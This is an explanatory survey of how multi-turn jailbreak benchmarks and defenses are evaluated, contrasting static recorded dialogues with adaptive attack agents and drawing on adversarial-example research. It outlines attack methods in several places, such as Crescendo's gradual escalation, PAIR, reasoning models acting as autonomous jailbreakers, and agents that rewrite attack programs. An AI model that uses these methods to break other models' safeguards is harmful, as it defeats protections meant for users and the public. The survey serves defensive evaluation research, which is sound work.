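# Why multi-turn defense benchmarks go stale against adaptive attack agents

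## What does a multi-turn defense benchmark measure?

A multi-turn defense benchmark tests whether a language model, together with any safeguards around it, resists attacks that unfold over several messages of one conversation. Developers train models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware, and some users try to get the refused material anyway. The benchmark runs a standard set of these attempts against a model and reports how many succeed. Researchers use this count to compare models and to judge whether a new safeguard works.

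Many of these benchmarks consist of prewritten conversations that testers send unchanged to each new model. A real attacker can change approach after a refusal, and that attacker may now be another language model.

### Attacks, defenses and judges

A *jailbreak* is an attempt by a user to make a model produce something its developer has set it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the person using it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's screening model to approve it.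 The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text with no firm boundary between them, so David C doubts that the vulnerability will ever be fully fixed.

A *defense* is anything meant to stop such attacks. Some defenses change the model itself, mostly through further training, while others filter its inputs or outputs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls these model-level and system-level defenses. Developers increasingly combine the two, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Because an attacker faces the whole system at once, the *target* of a test is the model together with any defenses around it.

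Somebody then has to decide whether an attack worked. This *judge* may be a person, a program or another language model. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. For a harmful result $y$, which the field calls a *behavior*, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the attack method, which produces $N$ test messages $x_i$. The target's reply to each message is $f_T(x_i)$, which is up to $T$ tokens (word fragments) long. The judge $c$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rate depends on the attack method and the judge as well as on the target.

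The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the judge. HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, counts a reply as a success if the target clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the code it wrote would not run. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) checked four existing judging methods against 100 hand-labeled replies. None agreed with the human labels more than 71% of the time, and one missed every harmful reply. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer dialogue benchmark, tested GPT-4.1-mini on an older set called CoSafe. The success rate was 1.9% with one judge model and 55.2% with another.

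### Why a conversation can succeed where one message fails

In an invented example, a bookshop's chat assistant must not give away the ending of a detective novel. It politely refuses when a customer asks for the murderer's name. Another customer asks who the characters are, then which of them were in the house that night, then how the detective clears the gardener, and then how he clears the cook. Each question is reasonable on its own, but after six answers only one name is left. This customer also learned from the assistant's answers, and asked about the doctor's train ticket after it turned vague about the doctor.

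A filter that checks messages one at a time would find nothing to stop when a user steers a conversation gradually toward a sensitive subject because, as *EvoFlint* (2026) points out, no individual turn looks harmful. The assistant's earlier answers also become part of the input for its next one. *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists what an attacker may want from the opening turns, none of which requires a harmful reply: context, related information, an innocent framing, or a cooperative model.

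The question about the train ticket depended on a reply. An attack is *closed-loop* if it uses the target's replies to choose its next message and *open-loop* if it ignores them. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, built a simulated user with both modes. In the open-loop mode, it followed a preset path of rising distress whatever the model answered. In the closed-loop mode, it chose each message based on the last reply and pushed further where the model had already yielded.

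The extra turns themselves help an attack against some models but not others. Jiang and colleagues scripted conversations that conceal the user's purpose, then compared each one with a single prompt that merged all the user's messages. The conversation succeeded more often on eight of ten models. On Llama 3 70B the success rate rose from 20% with the merged prompt to 68% with the conversation. On GPT-4o it rose from 65% to 82%, but a bare request succeeded less than 1% of the time, so most of the improvement over a bare request came from concealment rather than the extra turns. On Llama 3 8B the conversation did worse than the merged prompt, 20% against 37%. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *CoSafe* that two of their five models also gave fewer harmful answers in dialogue than to single prompts. They suggest that the added context sometimes helps a model avoid an unsafe answer.

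Extra turns help the attacker against most models but hurt against a few, so it makes sense to test single-turn and multi-turn attacks separately. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, ran both kinds of test on 15 proprietary models, and the two kinds ranked the models differently.

### Three things that share the name "benchmark"

Researchers use "benchmark" to mean a list of behaviors, a set of recorded attack dialogues, or a procedure that generates attacks during the test. The three go out of date in different ways.

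HarmBench is mainly a list of 510 behaviors, 400 text-only and 110 involving images. It specifies what an attacker should try to obtain and leaves the wording to whichever attack method a tester plugs in. A standard pipeline then collects the target's replies and passes them to the judge. The list ages slowly, as usage policies and search results change, since Mazeika and colleagues based it on four AI companies' policies and made sure that a good part of it asked for things a search engine would not readily supply. Developers could also train on the published behaviors, so the rules forbid tuning on the 410 in the test portion. The 18 attack methods that came with the first release go out of date faster because defenders can study each of them.

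A set of recorded dialogues also fixes the wording. The messages are its weak part, because somebody wrote them for the models of a particular year, or in direct conversation with those models. Once the dialogues are published, developers can also train against them. Such training can be effective. Jiang and colleagues brought the success rate of their own attack below 1% by training on multi-turn examples. This result does not establish how the trained models would fare against a conversation built on a different plan.

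A benchmark that specifies an attack procedure, such as *MT-JailBench*, generates new messages at every run. The attacker tries to elicit a given behavior. It sends a message, sees only the target's text reply, and uses that reply to write its next message. Such a benchmark ages with its attacker, since a procedure built around a 2024 model tests resistance to a 2024 attacker. The attacker consists of the model that writes the messages, the attack approaches it can use, the judge whose verdicts guide it, and the turn limit.

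Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn evaluation in general, express the difference between recorded and generated dialogue in terms of what determines the next message. In a static test the history $h_t$ is fixed in advance. In an interactive one the next input depends on the model's own reply $r_t$:

$$q_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid h_t, r_t)$$

A good answer from the target changes the rest of the attack in an interactive test, but not in a static one.

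### Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

The best-known set of recorded dialogues comes from an experiment in mid-2024. Several new defenses had cut the success rates of automated attacks to nearly zero, but each attack used only one message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced human red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to try to break the same defenses through an ordinary chat window.

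Human red teamers tested four defenses on 240 behaviors from HarmBench. All four defenses were built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it moves toward harmful content. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. Each red teamer had at most 30 minutes per behavior. If the attempt succeeded only in part, another red teamer started from scratch, and a third could step in when a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o then screened the successes that human reviewers had approved, so the human success rates are, if anything, too low.

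| Attack success rate (%) | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers, multi-turn | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0* |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4 | 5.8 | 35.0 | 0.0* |

*Figures from CYGNET's developers, possibly obtained with a different system prompt.

Li and colleagues report that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses with previously reported single-digit attack success rates under automated single-turn attacks. That headline fits LAT and CYGNET best. Human attackers passed 70% against three of the four defenses, but reached only 52% against RR. The third defense above 70%, DERTA, already failed often when Li and colleagues ran the automated attacks. CYGNET was also stronger than RR against automated attacks but weaker against people.

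The experiment does not isolate the effect of extra turns. The humans had several turns, but they also had professional experience and sometimes a colleague who tried again after them, while the automated attacks ran at default settings. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated results one-to-one. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, which suggests that the turns mattered, but nobody asked the red teamers to try with only one. Some of the automated attacks adapted to the target. GCG optimizes its text against the target's own weights, and PAIR has a language model revise its prompts. The low automated success rates therefore came partly from attacks that adapted within a single message, and they still did not predict what people could do over several.

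These results are dated. They come from research defenses on a small model with no filters around it, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that training against malicious attacks kept improving through 2025. The 70% figure comes from testing a generation of defenses against a changed form of attack, so it is not an estimate for a current product.

The successful conversations became the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset, which contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. Before publishing it, Li and colleagues removed the models' replies and many behaviors related to biological, chemical and computer security. Removing those behaviors was a sensible precaution, but it left the public dataset with fewer examples in the areas where the stakes are highest.

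### Four sets of recorded dialogues

MHJ is small compared with the other sets that researchers commonly replay, including the one from *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025). All four contain jailbreaks and no prompt injections. The counts of distinct aims come from Song and colleagues, who merged requests that meant nearly the same thing.

| Dataset | Source | Dialogues | Turns | Distinct aims | Construction |
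|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | Yu and colleagues | 1,400 | 3 | 961 | GPT-4 expanded single harmful prompts into dialogues with the attack question last |
| Red Queen | Jiang and colleagues | 56,000 | 3–5 | 656 | Llama 3.1 70B wrote 40 scenarios, into which the researchers inserted 1,400 harmful actions |
| SafeDialBench | Cao and colleagues | 4,053, Chinese and English | 3–10 | 1,078 (English part) | Annotators wrote each message in reply to GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM |
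| MHJ | Li and colleagues | 537 | 2–34 | 406 | Red teamers attacked four defended models; only successes stayed in |

The number of dialogues in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much it covers. Red Queen has a hundred times as many dialogues as MHJ but only about one and a half times as many distinct aims, because it reuses the same 40 scripts throughout.

How a benchmark was built matters more. CoSafe and Red Queen use scripts that were not adjusted turn by turn to a target's answers. SafeDialBench and MHJ contain dialogues that were adapted message by message, but only to the replies of GPT-4 or a defended Llama 3. The saved dialogues preserve the result of that adaptation but cannot adapt to a new target.

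The sets also differ in the context they give a new target. Cao and colleagues supply the recorded history, including replies that another model wrote. Jiang and colleagues supply the complete scripted scenario and judge only the target's answer to it. MHJ has no recorded replies, so the new target has to generate its own, and the next human message may respond to something the target never wrote.

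Benchmarks define even "attack success rate" differently. Yu and colleagues report 56% for Llama 2, which they compute from the drop in harmlessness between single prompts and dialogues, but their classifier marked 39.4% of the model's replies as harmful. Cao and colleagues have judges score every turn from 1 to 10 and use the worst turn's score for the whole dialogue.

Suppose a team replays one of these sets to a new target and the judge finds harm in two dialogues out of a hundred. The team has learned how the target responds to those messages, but it usually wants to claim that a person or an *attack agent* (a language model that writes attacks, reads the results and revises its approach) trying to break this target will seldom succeed. The inference from a low success rate to this claim is the one in dispute, and it assumes that the recorded messages are about as effective as those an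 attacker would write after seeing the target's refusals. A high success rate shows a weakness without that assumption, provided the judge is right, because each successful dialogue is itself a working attack.

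## What did research on adversarial examples learn about fixed attacks?

Researchers who study image classifiers drew the same inference for years, from attacks that failed to a model that was safe, and they were often wrong. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as truck or airplane. An *adversarial example* is a picture that somebody has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the classifier gets it wrong. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the attacker looks for a changed image $x'$ such that

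$$f(x')\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $f(x')$ is the class the classifier assigns to $x'$. The second condition means no color value in any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, the usual limit is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change the attacker is allowed to make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact figure is generally intractable, so testers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find errors that this one missed. A low attack success rate on recorded dialogues likewise gives only an upper bound on a defense's robustness.

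The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker has the network's weights, and uses them to compute how the classifier's error $L$ would respond to a small change in each pixel. The attack moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the error, brings the image back within the limit, and repeats:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y))\big)$$

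Projected gradient descent (PGD) works only if the gradient $\nabla_x L$, the slope of the model's error with respect to its input, indicates which changes to the input will increase the error. Many defenses turned out to distort this gradient while doing little to make the model more robust.

### Defenses published, then broken

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers that were meant to recognize and reject adversarial images. Six did much worse than believed against a strong general attack not tailored to the detector. Attacks designed for each detector got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

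One of the ten detectors was a network trained with an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks that did not take the detector into account. When Carlini and Wagner used the same algorithm to attack the network with its extra class included, every attempt succeeded, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger. An attacker who lacked the detector's parameters, and had to develop the attack on a copy trained on different data, still succeeded 98% of the time.

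The next year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random, or too large or small to use. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger attack, over more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimized their attack over the whole range of random choices and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

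The remaining two defenses performed as their designers claimed. Both used forms of *adversarial training*, in which developers compute adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. The better of the two kept a modest 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 despite a determined attempt to lower it.

By 2020 nearly every team that proposed a defense also tried an adaptive attack on it, up from close to none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had been tested this way, and circumvented all thirteen using existing techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without refitting it to the new one. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues had expected to hold kept some robust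 accuracy, falling from 30% to 11% in one form and from 55% to 37% in another.

Carlini worked on all three studies, so these totals partly reflect the skill of a few attackers and don't estimate how often an average defense fails against an average attacker. Cherry-picking probably doesn't explain the totals, because Athalye and colleagues took every eligible defense from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to cover different ideas and reported on every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

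### How one defense hid its weakness

Among the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, whose designers set out to make the gradient useless. Each layer of the network keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values in } \mathbf y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the $k$ largest, which makes the network's output jump. As the image changes, the error stays roughly level between jumps. The gradient at any point describes only the level stretch around it, so it doesn't show where the next jump is.

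The designers attacked their network with 20 to 40 steps of PGD and similar methods, and with adversarial images computed on a separately trained copy. They reported 50.0% accuracy for a version that combined the new layers with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues first gave PGD 400 steps. The error fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. Such images evidently existed nearby, and the search had no means of heading toward them. A plot of the error close to an unaltered image then showed the jumps. So they replaced the gradient at a single point with an average over the surrounding region:

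$$g(x)\propto\sum_{j}\Big[\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_j),y\big)+\nabla_x L\big(f(x-\delta_j),y\big)\Big]$$

Each estimate used 20,000 random disturbances $\delta_j$ of about the same size as the permitted change. Averaging over them smooths out the stretches and jumps in the error, leaving an overall slope that the attack can follow. After 100 steps of this attack, the classifier's accuracy was 0.16%.

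Images that fooled the model had existed within the permitted limit all along. The defense had removed the information that one kind of search relied on, and it had made adversarial training less effective than it would have been alone. A language model could score well on a published set of attack dialogues for a similar reason, if it has learned to recognize their wording.

### The rules that followed

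*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out how to test a defense. It starts from Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. A designer may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, unlike the design of the defense.

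The tester must also build the attack for the specific defense. Existing attacks, including their default settings, were tuned on existing defenses and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. Carlini and colleagues therefore call a test against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They want the tester to find out why known attacks fail and change them accordingly. Tramèr and colleagues add an informal "no free lunch" rule that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. The rule also applies to recorded dialogues, since a filter that blocked exactly the messages in a public dataset would pass a replay of that dataset perfectly and protect against almost nothing else.

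A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works, even when the attack was designed for that defense, because the attacker may have made a mistake. Carlini and Wagner made one when they attacked a detector that ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images from their first tailored attack. They then worked out that the quantity they were optimizing was poorly suited to gradient search, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time.

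Some mistakes in an attack can be detected from its results. An attack with no limit on how far it may change the image should always succeed. An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't, and doubling the number of steps should make no difference once the search has converged. When a result violates one of these expectations, the attack is probably at fault. Carlini and colleagues warn that passing these checks does not prove that a defense works, since a useless defense could probably pass them all. They also say that an attack must stay within the defender's stated limits. If a defense claims to withstand changes of up to 8 intensity levels per pixel, an attack that makes changes of 20 does not refute the claim.

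### A standard test for images

Following these rules takes skilled work for each defense and is easy to get wrong. Croce and Hein (2020) observed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even researchers who tried to follow them could produce a poor evaluation. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust for each new model. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and use different measures of error. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

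Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that used no randomness. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure.

A standard test could do this well because the problem was well defined. An attack succeeds if two class labels differ, so nobody disputes the result. The permitted changes form a small, exactly defined set. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, which suits gradient search, and the whole procedure takes fairly little compute.

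AutoAttack also fixes only the procedure and computes new images for every model. In that respect it is more like *MT-JailBench*, which generates its messages during the test, than a set of recorded dialogues. The closest thing in image research to replaying recorded dialogues is the transfer attack, which tests one model on adversarial images computed for another. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

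Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack, and it had more than 120 evaluations by 2021. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The leaderboard is trustworthy partly because it excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimization inside each prediction. These features often stop standard attacks without making a model much harder to fool, and no standard test evaluates such models reliably.

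Croce and colleagues worried that developers would adapt to AutoAttack, even for the models their leaderboard admits. They therefore asked outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where a built-in check flags a result as doubtful. Next to each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the top CIFAR-10 model in 2021, the AutoAttack figure was 66.58% and the lowest was 66.56%, but the lowest came from the model's own developers, so the agreement is not an independent check.

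On k-Winners-Take-All the gap was much wider:

| Attack | Accuracy remaining (%) |
|---|---|
| Designers' own tests | 52.4 |
| FAB | 79.3 |
| PGD version, usual error measure | 40.0 |
| PGD version, alternative error measure | 32.3 |
| Square Attack | 20.4 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 18.5 |
| Tailored attack | 0.16 |

The last row comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who tested a version with a reported accuracy of 50.0%, and the other rows come from Croce and Hein, so the comparison is approximate. The results still fit the diagnosis, since FAB, which depends on gradients, found no adversarial examples, while random search did best of the four attacks. The fixed set of attacks exposed most of the exaggeration in the defense's reported accuracy but still greatly overestimated its robustness.

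AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It only partly succeeded against two of those four, while their own attacks broke both completely. It could not run on many of the others, such as those that detect and reject adversarial images. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool could ever evaluate defenses comprehensively. In 2020 "automated" meant a fixed program, so their experience is weak evidence about an attack agent that can read a description of the defense and rewrite its approach.

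### What changes with language models

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al.) argues that most of what made AutoAttack possible is missing when the target is a language model. Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can change a pixel from 120 to 121. The gradient gives a direction in a continuous space where most points correspond to no word. Attackers therefore have no optimizer for text as dependable as PGD is for images, and the existing ones are slow and tend to produce gibberish. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) points out that GCG, one of the automated attacks that did poorly against the defended Llama models, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to write a 20-token suffix.

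Researchers also rarely limit what the attacker may type. Without a counterpart to the 8-step limit on pixel changes, two teams can test the same defense against attackers of very different power and both report the result as the defense's robustness.

Success is also harder to define. Testers can check whether a class label is wrong, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment, which they usually leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues note that an attack may fool this judge along with the target, so that the test records a successful attack as a failure. If a developer filters the target's answers with the same model that later scores them, the system will also look perfectly safe, because the judge will miss any harmful answer that the filter missed.

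For images, algorithms that need little compute find worst-case changes far better than any person could. For language models, Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that manual attacks still outperformed automated ones, citing the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks experiment. Newer attack agents may have narrowed or closed that gap. Where it remains, a standard automated test gives a much looser bound on robustness for text than AutoAttack does for images. Companies may also update their models between tests without announcing it, and a later team then cannot reproduce the score.

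Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, that language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers. A classifier must give the right answer for every class, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain behaviors in every context. Others think that layers of imperfect safeguards could make successful attacks rare enough in practice. Even if either view is right, a tester would still need a strong attack to find out whether a given defense works.

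## How does an attack agent adapt to a defense?

An attack agent works in a loop. It sends an attack to the target, gets a score for the reply, makes a change based on the score, and tries again. Gradient attacks on image classifiers used the same loop, with the gradient indicating the next change. An attack agent usually has only the target's words and a judge's verdict to guide its changes. It may change its next message, its next attempt, its own weights, or the program that produces its attacks.

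### The attack loop

Let $q_t$ be the attacker's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ the target's reply. The target $f$ writes each reply from the conversation up to that point:

$$h_t=(q_1,r_1,\dots,q_{t-1},r_{t-1},q_t),\qquad r_t\sim f(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

The attacker can use this history too, along with anything it kept from earlier attempts. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, write these two dependencies as separate formulas. Combined, they give the next message on attempt $k$ as

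$$q_{t+1}\sim A_\theta(\cdot\mid y,\,h_t,\,r_t,\,D_{k-1})$$

The attacker's target behavior is $y$, and $D_{k-1}$ is the record of its previous $k-1$ attempts and their scores. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the attacking model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $A$ is the attack program, the instructions and code around that model. It determines what the model reads, how many attacks it drafts and when it stops.

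The bookshop customer who asked about the doctor's train ticket was reacting to $r_t$. The same customer could come back the next day with a different opening question (using $D_{k-1}$), practice until good questions came by habit (changing $\theta$), or devise a new method of questioning (changing $A$). A static benchmark allows none of these changes.

### Adapting the next turn

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced an attack called Crescendo, which opens with harmless questions and builds on the target's own answers. They first carried it out by hand, then automated it with GPT-4, which reads the target's latest reply, summaries of the earlier replies and a judge's score before writing the next question. When the target refuses a question, the program deletes that question from the target's copy of the conversation but keeps it in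 the attacker's, so the attacker can adjust its next question while the target has no record of the failed one.

Russinovich and colleagues ran this attack ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks. GPT-4 also served as the judge. The attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini-Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded on 49 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini-Pro.

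Russinovich and colleagues also took questions that had succeeded against other models and sent them unchanged to these two. The old questions still worked on most tasks, and on some they succeeded at least 90% of the time. But they did worse than a fresh attack, and on a few tasks their success rate fell to almost zero. Some of the questions referred to answers that the new target had never given, so these results are a lower bound on what the old attacks could do with some editing. Because each turn depends on a particular model's reply, the researchers proposed running the automated attack itself as a benchmark instead of publishing a set of dialogues.

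The same attack, Crescendo, later often worked against circuit breakers, a type of defense that had stopped most single-turn attacks and that includes RR from the human red-teaming experiment. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo runs succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model with circuit breakers. In earlier work, single-turn attacks that were not used to train the defense had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different attacks and different judges, and the automated judge did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

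Crescendo needed a program to summarize replies, detect refusals and manage retries. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four attackers without most of that support: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem in private before they answer. Each received written instructions and one behavior to elicit, then conducted a ten-turn conversation without further help. The nine target models saw the whole conversation but not the attacker's private reasoning. The study used 70 behaviors in seven categories, such as cybercrime and weapons. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, reserving 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

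The headline success rate was 97.14%. This means that 68 of the 70 behaviors reached the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, so it is not the success rate against any particular model. The targets differed enormously:

| Target | Behaviors reaching the top score with at least one attacker (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4 |
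| GPT-4o | 61.4 |
| o4-mini | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9 |

The attackers differed almost as much. Across all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 got the top score on 90% of behaviors and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A benchmark that used only Qwen3 as its attacker would have made most of these targets look far safer than they were.

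Two control experiments help explain the results. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant model, DeepSeek-V3, reached the top score on only about 4% of them, so the conversations made a difference. They then gave the attacker's instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and tested it on a random subset of behaviors. Only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, but one non-reasoning model is limited evidence for that, and Qwen3's failure shows that reasoning alone was not enough.

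The attackers also depended on people for their ideas. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not work. The researchers' detailed instructions suggested ways to persuade the target, and the attackers adapted mostly by choosing their next move from those suggestions.

Hagendorff and colleagues tested one defense, adding a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked on ten behaviors, only 5 of 900 replies reached the top score. The attacker could react to the reminder's effects within each conversation, but in a stronger test, researchers would also revise the attacker's instructions to counter the reminder, as the rules from image research require.

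### Adapting the next attempt

PAIR, one of the automated attacks that did poorly against the defended Llama models, adapts between attempts. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) designed it so that the target receives a single message with no history. The attacking model receives its earlier messages, the replies and the scores, and writes a new message from scratch, so all the adaptation comes through $D_{k-1}$.

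Chao and colleagues ran PAIR for up to 30 separate searches per behavior, each with at most three attempts, or 90 queries in total. On 100 behaviors, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna, an open model, and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and never against Claude 2. Success was most likely on the first or second attempt of a search and further revision helped less, so much of PAIR's strength came from starting many searches.

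Chao and colleagues tested defenses without letting PAIR adapt to them. They used PAIR to find working prompts on undefended models, then sent those prompts to the same models with a defense in place. SmoothLLM, which answers several randomly altered copies of a prompt, reduced the success rate from 88% to 39% on Vicuna and from 51% to 10% on GPT-3.5. Recording the prompts before adding the defense made this a static test, because PAIR never saw a defended model's reply and couldn't revise its prompts in response. The lower rates show how many old prompts still worked, but they are weak evidence of what PAIR would have achieved with 90 queries to the defended system.

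Recorded datasets usually have this limitation. Those that keep only successful attacks, such as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, also lack the failures an attacker learns from. If a new target refuses the recorded attack, the test of that behavior ends, whereas an attacker would add the refusal to $D_k$ and try something else.

### Training the attacker

The record $D_{k-1}$ helps only while the attacker can reread it. Training stores what the attacker has learned in its weights, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The aim is to find the weights with the highest average score,

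$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[c(r,y)\big]$$

where $c$ is the judge and the average covers many behaviors $y$ and the replies $r$ that $A_\theta$ gets from the target $f$. Those replies depend on the defense, so the best weights do too.

In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), the attacker explores several conversations with a target, continuing each until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. The system in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps the target and the scorer separate from the training code, which makes it easier for a tester to replace either one and retrain the attacker for each new defense.

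The defender can also be trained. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes one mode that trains only the attacker and another that trains the attacker and defender in turns. In the second mode, any attacks saved from an earlier round were written for a defender that has since changed.

An attacker can update its weights during training without adjusting its messages during a conversation. The attacker in *SEMA* (2026), for example, learns from scored attempts but writes its messages without seeing the target's replies.

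Training can make an attacker stronger without giving it more turns or attempts during the test. Two evaluations that both allow ten turns and one attempt may therefore test the target against attackers of very different ability. Dialogues recorded before the training show only what the earlier, weaker attacker could do.

### Rewriting the attack program

Researchers who broke defenses for image classifiers had to work out why the usual attack failed and then write a better one. Coding agents can now do part of this work. Three projects from 2026 gave such an agent a method for generating attacks and a score to improve: *Claudini* (2026), Mao and colleagues (2026), and a Microsoft system described in *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026). The agent repeatedly edited the method, ran it and read the results.

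| Project | What the agent could change | Access to the target | Held-out test | Best comparison method (%) | Agent's method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | Algorithm that searches for a string of tokens | Weights and gradients | 40 harmful queries to a safety filter | 47.5 | 80 |
| *Claudini* | The same | Weights and gradients | 50 prompt injections against a hardened model | 82 | 100 |
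| Gautam and colleagues | Program that writes single prompts | Text replies | 200 prompts sent to five models not used in development | 23.0 | 40.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | Collection of explanations for why attacks work | Replies, tool use and visible files | One attack on each reserved case | 32.8 | 47.0 |

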